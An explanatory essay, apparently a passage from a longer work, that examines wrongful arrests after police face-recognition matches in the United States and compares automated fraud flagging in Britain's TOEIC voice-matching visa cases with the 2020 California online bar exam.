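Police seldom know which row applies to them. With a looser threshold of one false match per million comparisons, each search would match about ten innocent people. With no threshold, the top candidate would be innocent in at least 900 of the 1,000 searches in the last row.

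A high percentage in a police report doesn't establish that a face recognition match is correct. In three mistaken matches, software reportedly linked Robert Dillon to a suspect in Florida at 93%, Jalil Richardson to another at 85%, and Jason Killinger to a man banned from a Nevada casino at 100%. Such figures usually measure similarity, as an AI-writing percentage does. Richardson spent nearly three months in jail over a stolen car, although records showed he had been at work about 400 miles away, according to TheGrio's *North Carolina man says AI misidentification led to wrongful arrest* (2026). The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office maintains that the match was only one factor in his arrest.

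### A lead, not probable cause

The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy, like the New York police's rule, treats a match as a lead and not as probable cause for an arrest or search warrant.

This strictness is reasonable even though probable cause doesn't require even a 50% probability of guilt. In the middle row of the table, 83% of the matches are correct, but that figure depends on knowing the error rate and the chance that the culprit is in the database, and a detective with a grainy photo knows neither. Checking where the suspect was that day is also usually easy, and much less harmful than jailing the wrong person.

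The November 2026 ruling in Kentucky shows what can happen when a detective skips that check. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* describes the case in detail. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran the man's face through a recognition system, which returned a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. The pictures in the court file suggest the two men had little in common beyond being Black and having facial hair.

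Kilmer swore that he had found the mugshot using investigative tools and that it matched the video. He didn't mention face recognition. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where a grand jury indicted him after his release on bail. Prosecutors dropped the case in May because he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

Osorio sued, and Kilmer claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. No earlier case had specifically forbidden an arrest based only on face recognition, but Judge Chad Meredith thought any reasonable officer would have known not to make one. He imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, about each person he passes in the street and then tells a judge that he used "investigative tools".

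The comparison is unfair, as Meredith partly conceded, because a match contains real information, unlike the toy's answer. But Kilmer's alleged conduct, hiding from the judge the one fact that would have made the judge ask for more evidence, would have been wrong even with a much better tool. The ruling is limited because Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true, Kilmer may still win immunity once the evidence is presented, and other courts don't have to follow a trial judge.

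### What Detroit agreed to

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family and held him overnight over the 2018 theft of several watches from a shop (Jones, 2026). A face recognition search using a poor security-camera image had returned an old driving licence photo of him. A detective then showed six photos to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had not been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the video.

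Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024 without admitting liability. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) includes the settlement terms as an attachment, and the court can enforce them for four years.

| Step | What Detroit police need |
|---|---|
| Running a search | Reasonable suspicion that it will help an investigation into a serious violent crime or first-degree home invasion |
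| Reporting a lead | Agreement between two examiners and a supervisor |
| Holding a photo line-up | Independent, reliable evidence that the person committed the crime, in addition to the match |
| Making an arrest or requesting a warrant | Independent, reliable evidence in addition to both the match and the line-up, and written approval from two commanding officers |

Under these rules, police could not have run the search that led to Williams, because stealing watches from a shop isn't on the list of crimes that allow one. They also couldn't have shown the contractor a line-up, because a witness must have seen the culprit in person. An officer who doesn't know which photo shows the suspect must now present the photos one at a time, and nobody may tell the witness that police used face recognition.

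Detectives must attach a report on the search to any warrant request. The report includes the probe image before and after editing, lists anything that makes the image less reliable, and gives the number of other photos of the matched person in the database. That number is useful because a match is more doubtful if the software returned one old photo of a man but not four newer ones. The city also had to audit arrests that followed searches between February 2017 and August 2023, and notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence.

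The settlement lists phone data, DNA and eyewitness testimony as examples of independent evidence, but doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. A neighbour who recognised the culprit during the crime could provide good independent testimony, but a stranger who first identified the suspect in a line-up could not, and a hurried detective might miss the difference. Williams would prefer the police not to use the technology at all, according to Fortune (2024).

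### Why a witness may repeat the software's mistake

A line-up is supposed to test a suspicion that police formed for other reasons. If they suspect a man because his car was near the crime, he probably looks nothing like the culprit unless he is the culprit, so a witness who picks him out adds strong evidence against him. If software chose him because his face resembles the culprit's, even an honest witness with a good memory may pick him because of that resemblance, even if he is innocent.

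Suppose witnesses pick the culprit 60% of the time when his photo is in the line-up. They might pick an innocent man whom police suspect because of his car 5% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 12. If software had selected the innocent man from 10 million faces, they might pick him 40% of the time, which gives a ratio of only 1.5. Starting from even odds, an identification raises the probability of guilt to 92% in the first case and 60% in the second. A detective who treats the second case like the first will be far too confident that the suspect is guilty.

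Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in 2023. They had held a line-up after a face recognition match, and the victim had picked her. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but the woman in the security video was not visibly pregnant. In a brief for Woodruff, the ACLU (2024) argues that a witness identification based solely on a search result is inherently suggestive.

Robert Dillon's case had the same weakness. In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a young girl to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the security video on a screen, and a search with those photos returned Dillon, who lived about 300 miles away. A restaurant employee then picked Dillon from a line-up, according to WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026). Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely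 Identifies Florida Man* (2026) calls the match the only evidence against him, which leaves out the line-up but is nearly right because the line-up added so little.

The police had better ways to check. The culprit had collected food ordered in advance, so the restaurant might have had a name and a payment record. Its manager thought the culprit was a regular customer, which was unlikely to be true of Dillon, who lived at the other end of the state. A search of number-plate cameras did not find Dillon's vehicles in the area, though he could have travelled in someone else's. Dillon alleges in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the investigating officer left the plate search, the poor quality of the image and his denial out of the warrant application. Prosecutors dropped the charge after his lawyer produced evidence that he had been at work that day.

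Comparing the match with the original video is a poor test, as is a line-up, because the software has already selected for facial resemblance. An officer who finds a resemblance therefore learns little. A second examiner may catch a careless choice but is still comparing the same two faces, which also limits the value of the EU's rule that two people must verify a match separately.

Features that the software didn't use are more informative. Michael Oliver, another man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, had tattoos that the thief didn't, as Jones notes. Angela Lipps, whom Fargo police had arrested over the bank thefts, has a neck tattoo that the suspect in the video lacked, according to her complaint. In New York, police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a match and a line-up, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. A difference in height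 or permanent tattoos can clear a suspect, but a similar height is weak evidence against one.

Contrary evidence helps only if officers take it seriously, and automation bias can lead them to dismiss it. When casino security in Reno stopped Killinger in 2023, he had several identity documents in his own name. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the police officer suspected Killinger of having a conspirator in the state's licensing department, and that a sergeant advised arresting him so that they could check his fingerprints. The officer later testified that the arrest required corroboration and that he had none.

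Attack of the Fanboy reports that Clare Garvie of the Policing Project counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests after face recognition matches in the United States. There may be others, because a suspect may never find out that police used the software. The count can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many matches have led to arrests.

### What police must disclose

Judges and prosecutors can catch these mistakes only if they know how the police found the suspect. Even then, they may not look closely. In the Jacksonville case in which an impostor sent a stranger's photos to an undercover officer, a judge approved the arrest warrant and prosecutors continued to pursue the charges. The man in the photos had to live apart from his two young children, and the case cost his family $45,000, according to The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father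 his freedom* (2026).

An Ohio judge threw out evidence from a search of Qeyeon Tolbert's apartment in a murder case. In a shop's video from six days after the shooting, a Cleveland detective had seen a man who seemed to have the same build, clothing and walk as the killer, Gizmodo reports. He sent the video for a face search with Clearview AI, whose database consists of photos from the internet, and the search returned Tolbert. Even a perfect match would have identified only the man in the shop, so the link to the murder still depended on the detective's impression.

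The warrant application didn't explain the use of Clearview or its limits, according to Bloomberg Law. In September 2025 an appeals court reversed the decision to exclude the evidence, but only because the trial judge had not properly stated his reasons. It sent the case back to him. NACDL's *Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026) shows that the state was appealing again by April 2026, so the courts haven't yet settled in this case what a detective must disclose.

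Excluding the evidence in such a case may let a guilty person go free. The detective can easily avoid exclusion by investigating further before applying for the warrant and describing the search honestly in the application.

Defendants also need details of the search to prepare for trial. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors to disclose information about the system, its error rates and the search that led to the defendant. The full candidate list can be particularly useful, since it may show that the software ranked several other people above the defendant. Fan (2025) proposes that all suspects identified this way receive notice and disclosure before trial, and that expert witnesses explain to juries how such identifications go wrong. Most criminal cases end in guilty pleas, so early disclosure would probably help more defendants than expert testimony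 would.

### State laws

There is no federal law on police face recognition, but about fifteen states had limited its use by the end of 2024. Besides the laws in Washington and Colorado, one of the more detailed is Maryland's, which took effect in October 2024. It restricts searches to certain crimes and requires prosecutors to tell defendants that police used the technology. A match can't be the sole basis for probable cause, so police also need "additional, independently obtained evidence". The ACLU of Maryland urged the state police to make clear in their model policy that a photo line-up doesn't count as such evidence. Without that clarification, police could comply with the law and still repeat the mistake in Dillon's case.

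Massachusetts and Montana require a judge's approval for many face recognition searches. This requirement can prevent trivial or improper searches but not false matches, because the judge decides before anyone knows the result.

Virginia forbids police to use a match in a warrant application to establish probable cause, although a defendant may use one as evidence of innocence. The rule keeps a weak match from supporting an arrest, but it could leave the judge unaware that the investigation began with face recognition. Detroit's approach of attaching the report seems better, because the judge can then ask whether the other evidence is independent of the match. Kentucky requires a model policy that explains how matches relate to probable cause, according to FindLaw. The Florence police had such a rule, which Kilmer allegedly ignored.

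### The police case and the accuracy tests

Police value face recognition because it can give them a name when they have nothing else. New York's police reported possible matches in 68 murders and 66 rapes in 2019. That August, they used it to identify, within about an hour, a man who had left rice cookers that looked like bombs in a subway station. Face recognition can also help defendants. In Florida, a man accused of killing his friend by reckless driving said he had been the passenger, and his lawyers used Clearview to find the stranger who had pulled him from the car. The stranger confirmed his account, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

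The older methods are also unreliable. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to more than two-thirds of the first 375 convictions that DNA evidence overturned in the United States. A ban on face recognition would make police rely more on witnesses looking through mugshots, who can also pick out an innocent lookalike. But New York's figures count possible matches, not correct ones, and a few successes don't show how often a typical search succeeds.

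The best evidence on the software itself comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms from many companies. In its 2018 evaluation, the best algorithms failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches of a database of 12 million people, compared with 4% in 2014. In 2025 the Japanese company NEC reported an error rate of 0.07% in a NIST test of the same size.

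James Craig, Detroit's former police chief, estimated that the technology would misidentify people about 96% of the time if police used it by itself, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in the Williams case. This was a rough estimate, not a test result, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with NIST's figures. NIST's lowest error rates come from clear, front-facing photos of people who are in the database. Detroit's detectives were searching with whatever images a shop's camera had recorded, and the culprit often may not have been in the database.

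NIST also tests searches for people who aren't in the database, using a threshold to limit false matches. Police who ask for a list of candidates without a threshold lose that protection. Virginia requires an algorithm to find the right person at least 98% of the time in a NIST test, but this does little to protect innocent people because it measures success only when the right person is in the database.

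In 2019 NIST found that many algorithms produced far more false matches for some demographic groups than for others. In searches of American mugshots, the rates were highest for Black women. The best algorithms showed much smaller differences, so a police force needs to know which algorithm it is using. Most of the people in the known wrongful-arrest cases are Black, though Dillon and Lipps are not.

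NIST's figures also don't measure how accurately a person chooses from the list. In an Australian experiment published in 2015, passport officers made mistakes on about half of the candidate lists they checked and did no better than students, although specially trained examiners made fewer mistakes. A police force could test the whole process by repeating searches from closed cases in which DNA or other strong evidence had identified the culprit. It would need to run each search twice, once with the culprit's photos in the database and once without, and record how often its examiners named an innocent person.

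## What happened when one detection system was used to judge thousands of people?

Wrongful arrests after face matches tend to come to light one at a time, but in 2014 the British government acted on tens of thousands of automated matches at once. It cancelled the visas of people who, according to the company that set their English tests, had someone else take the tests for them. In 2020, software monitoring California's bar exam flagged more than a third of candidates, but the state bar had upheld fewer than 2% of those flags by the time results came out.

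### Voice matching in the TOEIC test

Britain made an approved English test a condition of most student visas in April 2011. One approved test was the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), set by Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American non-profit that let local centres run the exam. On 10 February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast undercover footage of cheating at two centres. Candidates stood aside while proxies with better English took the speaking test for them, and an invigilator read out the answers to a multiple-choice paper. According to the Upper Tribunal's 2022 judgment in *DK and RK*, one centre promised a "guaranteed pass" for £500, about three times the official fee. The proxies got £50 per exam.

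ETS then searched its recordings for proxies. Its software compared the speaking tests with one another, not with a sample of each candidate's real voice, to find the same voice under different names. A match therefore meant that one person had apparently spoken in at least two candidates' tests, and one of those tests could in principle have been the speaker's own.

The main figures come from *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) by the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending. ETS checked 66,471 tests, including 58,458 from the UK. The software flagged 58,464 of all the tests checked (88%). Two trained listeners independently checked each flagged test. They confirmed 33,735 of the flags (58%) and had at least some doubt about the other 24,729.

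Those doubts cleared hardly anyone. After looking at the pattern of results at each test centre, ETS put the UK tests into three classes.

| Class | UK tests | Meaning | Effect on the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 33,663 | ETS saw clear evidence of a proxy | The government cancelled the visa and allowed no retake |
| Questionable | 22,476 | ETS wasn't confident in the result, for example because the centre had many invalid tests | The visa stayed valid, but extending it required a new test and an interview |
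| Released | 2,222 | ETS accepted the result | None |

A candidate could therefore remain under suspicion because of what other people at the same centre had done. ETS also seems to have declared 462 more tests invalid than its listeners had confirmed. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, couldn't tell the auditors how many results ETS had changed at this stage.

### Visas and appeals

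The Home Office told people with invalid results to leave the country immediately. Five of its officials had visited ETS in 2014 and listened to a few recordings, but none had expertise in the technology. The ministry didn't commission an independent expert until 2016. By February 2017, it had cancelled or shortened visas, or decided to remove people, in more than 35,000 linked cases. By March 2019, at least 11,356 people with invalid or questionable results had left Britain, 2,468 of them by force, though some may have left for unrelated reasons.

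Some people could appeal only after leaving the UK, so they had to find British lawyers and witnesses while abroad. In December 2017 the courts ruled that such appeals gave people too little protection, because so much depended on hearing them testify.

People with a TOEIC flag won 3,714 (40%) of the 9,277 first-level appeals that tribunals heard and decided. This success rate doesn't measure how many flags were false, because most people had to appeal on human rights grounds, and someone who had cheated could still win if they had since started a family in Britain. In May 2018, for example, 15 of the 18 successful appellants had a British child or spouse.

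Of the appeals it lost, the Home Office analysed the reasons for only 385, all decided by September 2016. In 65 of them, the appellant showed that they took the test honestly. In another 219, the Home Office failed to prove cheating.

### How many matches were wrong?

Nobody knows how many people were wrongly accused because of the matching, since ETS had never used the technique on TOEIC before and didn't test it on a control group first. In 2015 an expert for the National Union of Students suggested that the software might be wrong in 1% to 20% of cases, and human listeners in up to 30%. Multiplying the two highest figures gives 6%, or about 2,000 of the 33,735 confirmed flags, which is also his upper estimate of the number of people affected. This assumes that the listeners' mistakes were independent of the software's, but two very similar voices could cause both to make the same mistake.

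The Home Office's expert started from an error rate of 2%, which ETS had found in a pilot with a different English test. Because listeners had rejected 42% of the software's matches, he concluded that far fewer than 1% of people had been wrongly identified. The two figures are consistent only if the listeners rejected a large number of correct matches. He thought they had, since they were supposed to reject any match they doubted. But they might also have rejected so many because the software did much worse on TOEIC than in the pilot. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how well its listeners performed, and neither heard many recordings.

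By 2022 the tribunal had error-rate estimates of 1% and perhaps 3%. If these are the percentages of invalid results that were wrong, between about 340 and 1,010 UK results were wrong. Each invalid result would still be at least 97% likely to be correct, which easily meets the balance of probabilities. That standard therefore can't protect the people wrongly accused unless they have evidence that sets their cases apart.

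The test marks support the claim of widespread fraud. Of the people with invalid results, 92% had scored as fluent speakers, compared with 28% of those ETS cleared. But the National Audit Office found 100 invalid speaking tests with marks below the level required for study, and someone paid to take the test would be expected to score higher. The Home Office replied that some visas needed only a low mark, but it had not investigated such anomalies.

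Even a perfect voice match leads to a false accusation if the recording has the wrong name on it. The audio files lacked their original time, date and location stamps. One student told the auditors that the Home Office had recorded his test as taking place in Leicester, but his bank records showed he was in London that day. He was told that this proved nothing, because a proxy could have taken the test for him. This reply did not address the possibility that a record with the wrong city was also linked to the wrong recording.

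### SM and Qadir

The first court challenges were judicial reviews, in which judges couldn't examine the evidence closely. The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, examined it closely in *SM and Qadir* in 2016.

The Home Office had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the two appellants had cheated. The tribunal first asked whether the Home Office had produced enough evidence to require an answer from them, which lawyers call the evidential burden. The voice-matching evidence narrowly met this burden. The tribunal then considered the appellants' answers and decided that the Home Office had not proved the fraud.

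According to Counsel's *SM and another v Secretary of State the Home Department*, the tribunal heard from both appellants and a voice recognition expert, and accepted the expert's criticism of the government's evidence without hesitation. The government's two witnesses were unimpressive and its evidence suffered from "multiple frailties and shortcomings", as quoted in Free Movement's *Tribunal rejects Home Office fraud allegation in ETS case* (2016). The witnesses had no expertise in voice recognition, so they could hardly defend ETS's method.

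The Court of Appeal confirmed twice later that year that the same evidence was enough to require an answer, according to the Upper Tribunal's *IA/40662/2014* (2018). In January 2017, a High Court judge gave more weight to ETS's results because of the government's new expert report. But the Home Office's representatives conceded that neither the report nor ETS's classification could prove by itself that a person had cheated.

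### DK and RK

Five years later, in *DK and RK*, the tribunal viewed the government's evidence much more favourably. It held that the evidence was "amply sufficient" to prove fraud on the balance of probabilities unless the appellant could answer it. A group of MPs and peers had called the evidence "confused, misleading, incomplete and unsafe" in 2019, according to EIN's *New decision departs from SM and Qadir* (2022). The tribunal could not consider the group's report because of parliamentary privilege, but it did read what three experts had told the group.

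The tribunal first considered the fraud as a whole. By 2019, criminal courts had convicted 25 people involved in faking the tests. These licensed centres had certainly sold passes, although such an accusation would normally seem unlikely. The tribunal therefore had to decide only whether the appellant was one of the thousands who had cheated. This is a base-rate argument made without numbers, much like Baroness Hale's about the lion beside the open enclosure.

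The judges then found the voice matching "overwhelmingly reliable", though not conclusive. They accepted that 1% or even 3% of the matches might be false, but saw no basis for a higher figure. ETS had a reputation to protect and no known reason to exaggerate the fraud. But the government had suspended its licence, so it might also have wanted to look strict.

When the judges considered how recordings were labelled, they noted that a computer generated a unique number when each candidate logged in, and that a centre selling passes would take care to credit them to its customers. Professor Sommer, who testified for DK, described ways recordings could have gone astray, but he had no evidence that any had and thought accidental errors were very unlikely. The tribunal answered that nearly all evidence may be wrong, so an appellant needs some reason to think it is wrong in their own case.

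The two appellants had little evidence to support their cases. Both accepted that the voice on their recording was someone else's. DK said he had wanted a test centre near his home in south-east London, yet he had travelled to Watford, on the other side of the city. RK's speaking mark on her first test was too low. She denied taking the second test, which produced the mark she needed.

The tribunal also held that the burden of proof stays with the Home Office throughout, correcting a common misunderstanding. Earlier judges had described the burden as passing back and forth like a boomerang, and the auditors wrote that it lay on the individuals. In practice, though, someone who can't answer strong evidence will probably lose wherever the burden lies.

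The reasoning is stronger against an accidental mix-up than against deliberate fraud by a test centre. A correct voice match can't show who arranged a substitution. Sommer suggested that a centre might have replaced genuine answers to improve its results. A candidate might not have noticed if this happened after the exam. The tribunal also quoted trial evidence about a Nepalese woman with good English who protested when a proxy insisted on taking her test. Using the certificate would still have been dishonest because she knew what had happened, but she hadn't paid for a proxy or wanted one.

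The tribunal was also too quick to dismiss good English as evidence. It accepted that poor English could support an accusation, but said that good English didn't count in a candidate's favour, because fluent people also have reasons to cheat. But if poor English makes cheating more likely, good English must make it at least slightly less likely. If 40% of those who cheated had poor English, but only 10% of honest candidates did, good English would lower a 97% probability of cheating to about 96%. The tribunal was right that this wouldn't change most cases, but it could matter alongside other evidence.

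Records from the criminal trials could have provided a better check on the matching. Police or investigators had recovered lists from two centres that appeared to name the proxies for particular candidates. Comparing those names with ETS's results would have shown how many known proxies the matching had detected. Any candidate with an invalid result but no proxy on an otherwise complete list would have warranted further review.

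### After the ruling

Two months later, according to NLJ's *Immigration* (2022), the Court of Appeal allowed a Home Office appeal in a case where the Upper Tribunal had faulted a judge for not engaging with the parliamentary report. Parallel Parliament records that the government told Parliament it saw no need for a major change of approach.

Some appeals could still succeed after *DK and RK*, although the Home Office sometimes argued as if none could. In one case it argued in its written grounds that a person whose voice wasn't on the recording could only allege a mix-up, which was "bound to fail". Its representative accepted at the Upper Tribunal that this misdescribed the ruling. In 2025, the government complained in the Upper Tribunal case *UI-2025-000080* that a judge had overstated the chance of a false positive.

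By March 2019, 4,157 people accused because of invalid results had gained some form of permission to stay, and 477 of them were British citizens. The Home Office hadn't tracked why they were allowed to stay. It had recovered £1.6 million from the ETS subsidiary that ran the tests, and it estimated its own costs at £21 million.

### The California bar exam

California held its first remote bar exam, the test for admission to practise law, in October 2020. The State Bar of California counted 9,301 candidates, of whom 8,920 took the exam online. Their own cameras recorded them, and ExamSoft's software searched the recordings for anything unusual.

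The software flagged 3,190 candidates, or 36% of those who took the California bar exam online. It reacted to phones and food, but also to people looking away from the screen, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Third of California Online Bar Exams Cited for Possible Cheating* (2020). Candidates had to keep their eyes in view throughout each section, which lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The digital rights group EFF blamed at least some flags on technical faults in the software.

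A human proctor also reviewed the recordings, and then the State Bar did its own review. Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* quotes ExamSoft as saying it made no decisions about cheating. The State Bar dropped most of the flagged cases and sent 432 candidates notices of a suspected violation. They had ten days to respond, according to ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review*.

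Staff then watched the videos of these 432 candidates again. Bloomberg Law reports that they would uphold a notice only if they found "clear and convincing evidence" of a violation. This is a higher standard of proof than the British tribunals used. By 8 January 2021 the State Bar had upheld 47 notices, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021), while ABA Journal's *California releases bar exam results* reports that it had not upheld 376. The other nine may still have been undecided.

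Not all of the 47 had cheated in the ordinary sense, since the upheld violations included leaving the camera's view and having food or a drink in the room.

### Why more flags survived in Britain

The table compares the two cases at each stage, counting tests for TOEIC and people for the bar exam.

| Stage | TOEIC | California bar exam |
|---|---|---|
| Checked by software | 66,471 | 8,920 |
| Flagged | 58,464 (88%) | 3,190 (36%) |
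| Flags left after the first human review | 33,735 (58%) | 432 (14%) |
| Flags upheld after the person could respond | No comparable figure | 47 (1.5%) |

The fair comparison is between 58% and 14%, because the British figure dates from before any candidate could respond. That figure was also different earlier in the review, when ETS's listeners had confirmed over 80% of about 33,000 flags. The tribunal cited the earlier figure without giving the lower final one.

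These overturn rates don't measure accuracy, because nobody tested the reviewers on cases with known answers. ETS's listeners may have confirmed false matches, and the State Bar may have cleared people who cheated. Some of the 5,730 online candidates whom the software didn't flag may also have cheated.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the software flagged. The same voice in two candidates' tests is close to direct evidence of impersonation, if the match and the names are right. Honest people often look away from a screen, so even an excellent reviewer would have to reject most flags for doing so. Organised fraud was also common at the British test centres, and nothing suggests that anything similar happened in California.

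The reviewers also had different tasks. State Bar staff could watch the candidate and see whether the supposed phone was a calculator or whether someone had just leaned out of view. ETS's listeners could judge only whether two voices were the same, not see who had taken the test, and automation bias may have influenced them. ETS needed about 70 more staff, in addition to the original 19, to get through the work. The new staff had some training and an experienced partner, and ETS dropped a few who didn't meet its standard, but nobody has published their error rates.

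A rejected flag normally ended the matter in California, but in Britain most people whose flags the listeners doubted still had a "questionable" result and couldn't extend their visas without another test.

The State Bar asked for a response before it decided whether to uphold a notice, and about 87% of the notices had failed by early January. This doesn't prove the responses made the difference, because staff also rewatched the videos under a strict standard. The Home Office cancelled visas first and left people to challenge the decision afterwards. Some people with a good answer may never have given it, because they had already left the country or couldn't afford a lawyer. Some students had spent more than £40,000 on their cases, according to the campaign group Migrant Voice.

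Access to the recordings is harder to compare. A candidates' petition, *Fairness for State Bar of California Online Bar Takers*, claims that the State Bar promised in July 2020 to let examinees see their videos, but doesn't establish that it did. The State Bar planned to keep the data of candidates under notice until it resolved their cases, according to a California Supreme Court letter published by Law360.

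In Britain, ETS at first released no recordings, and later gave people short clips. A stranger's voice on a clip doesn't help the student much, because it could mean either that a proxy took the test or that the file was mislabelled. A student who heard her own voice would have had strong evidence that the accusation was false, but in 2014 she could have lost her visa before she could listen to the recording.
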